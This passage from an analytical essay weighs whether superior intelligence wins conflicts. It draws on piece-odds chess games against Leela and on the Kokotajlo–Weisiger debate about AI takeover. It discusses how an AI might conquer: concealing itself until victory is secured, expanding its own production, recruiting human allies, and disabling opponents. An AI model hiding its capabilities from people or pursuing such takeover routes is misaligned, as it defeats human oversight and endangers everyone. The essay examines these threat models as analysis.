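Xiong was the only player to win the prize, after more than 400 games by masters and grandmasters at that speed. Kaufman estimates that in blitz a human needs to be close to international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even when Leela has no queen. An amateur rated 1100 had easily beaten Stockfish with the same material advantage. Although the conditions differed, the contrast suggests that training an engine to play at a disadvantage matters a great deal.

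Kaufman estimates from the rook games that people play about 600 Elo points better in long games than in blitz, an advantage large enough to score about 97% in ordinary chess. The estimate is rough because the long and fast games had different players. Still, it suggests that a slower but better-equipped side can defend its lead much more easily if the crisis leaves it time to think.

The extra pieces were also worth little to players who could not use them well. In Jerusalem, every human who won with an extra rook scored at least 97% on a chess site's measure of accuracy, while some losers reached 90–92%. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points around international master level but perhaps only 50 between typical eight-year-olds. A badly run army with twice as many tanks may likewise gain little from them. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*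 compares facing Leela to playing while tired, with one blunder after another.

### What chess leaves out

Chess is close to a pure test of decision quality, with almost no execution. Both players see the whole board, and every piece immediately goes where its player sends it, without late reports, frightened soldiers or broken bridges.

Titotal argues that war would favour the more intelligent side in some ways that chess does not, because war involves secrets, new technology, betrayal and many more possible strategies. But unreliable execution would reduce the value of long, precise plans. If each move has a 90% chance of being carried out, a plan that needs ten exact moves works only 35% of the time. Even a brilliant general might choose a crude plan that needs two moves, because it works 81% of the time.

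A chess player also cannot build more pieces or recruit the opponent's pawns, and the pieces cannot refuse to fight. So chess can't show whether an AI's factories would outgrow its rival's, or whether an AI could gain allies as Cortés did. Chess players also agree on when the game is over, whereas a defeated population can keep resisting for years.

In a more useful experiment, researchers would hide part of the board, delay some moves and make some pieces fail to move as ordered. They could then vary the material advantage and the rate of failed orders separately. If the stronger player's advantage fell sharply as orders became less reliable, that would support the view that organisation limits what a brilliant leader can achieve. If the stronger player learned to win with simpler plans, better decisions would look more valuable.

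### The premises in dispute

Kokotajlo and Weisiger can both accept that armies waste a great deal. Weisiger accepts that AI could give a large advantage over a military unprepared for modern war, and Kokotajlo claims only that a small force can occasionally conquer much larger ones. They disagree more about how quickly an advantage would grow and whether opponents would unite against it.

Titotal thinks an AI discovered early could face all the world's armies while it still depended on humans for electricity and computers. A reader replied that a superior intelligence would not reveal itself until it had secured victory. They disagree mostly about whether the AI could stay hidden. If it could do so while it gained resources, its initial weakness would matter much less.

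Control of production matters just as much. If people still have to build the weapons, shortages will soon limit the gains from faster research and planning. An AI that could expand its own factories might turn better decisions into more machines, and use those machines to build still more. The chess results offer no evidence on this, and the conquistadors relied on allies rather than faster production.

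The two sides of this debate also mean different things by victory. Weisiger mostly considers states that want to impose their preferred policies on other people, while some fears about AI concern a system that would be satisfied with disabling its opponents. His evidence from Afghanistan and Iraq is strong evidence against an easy occupation, but much weaker evidence against a victory that only requires disabling the enemy.

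Governments' beliefs about these premises could affect the risk of war. A state that expects the first country with advanced AI to dominate the world has a reason to race in secret, or even to attack before a rival succeeds. Weisiger thinks such wars are unlikely if leaders share his view that the first country's advantage would be limited.
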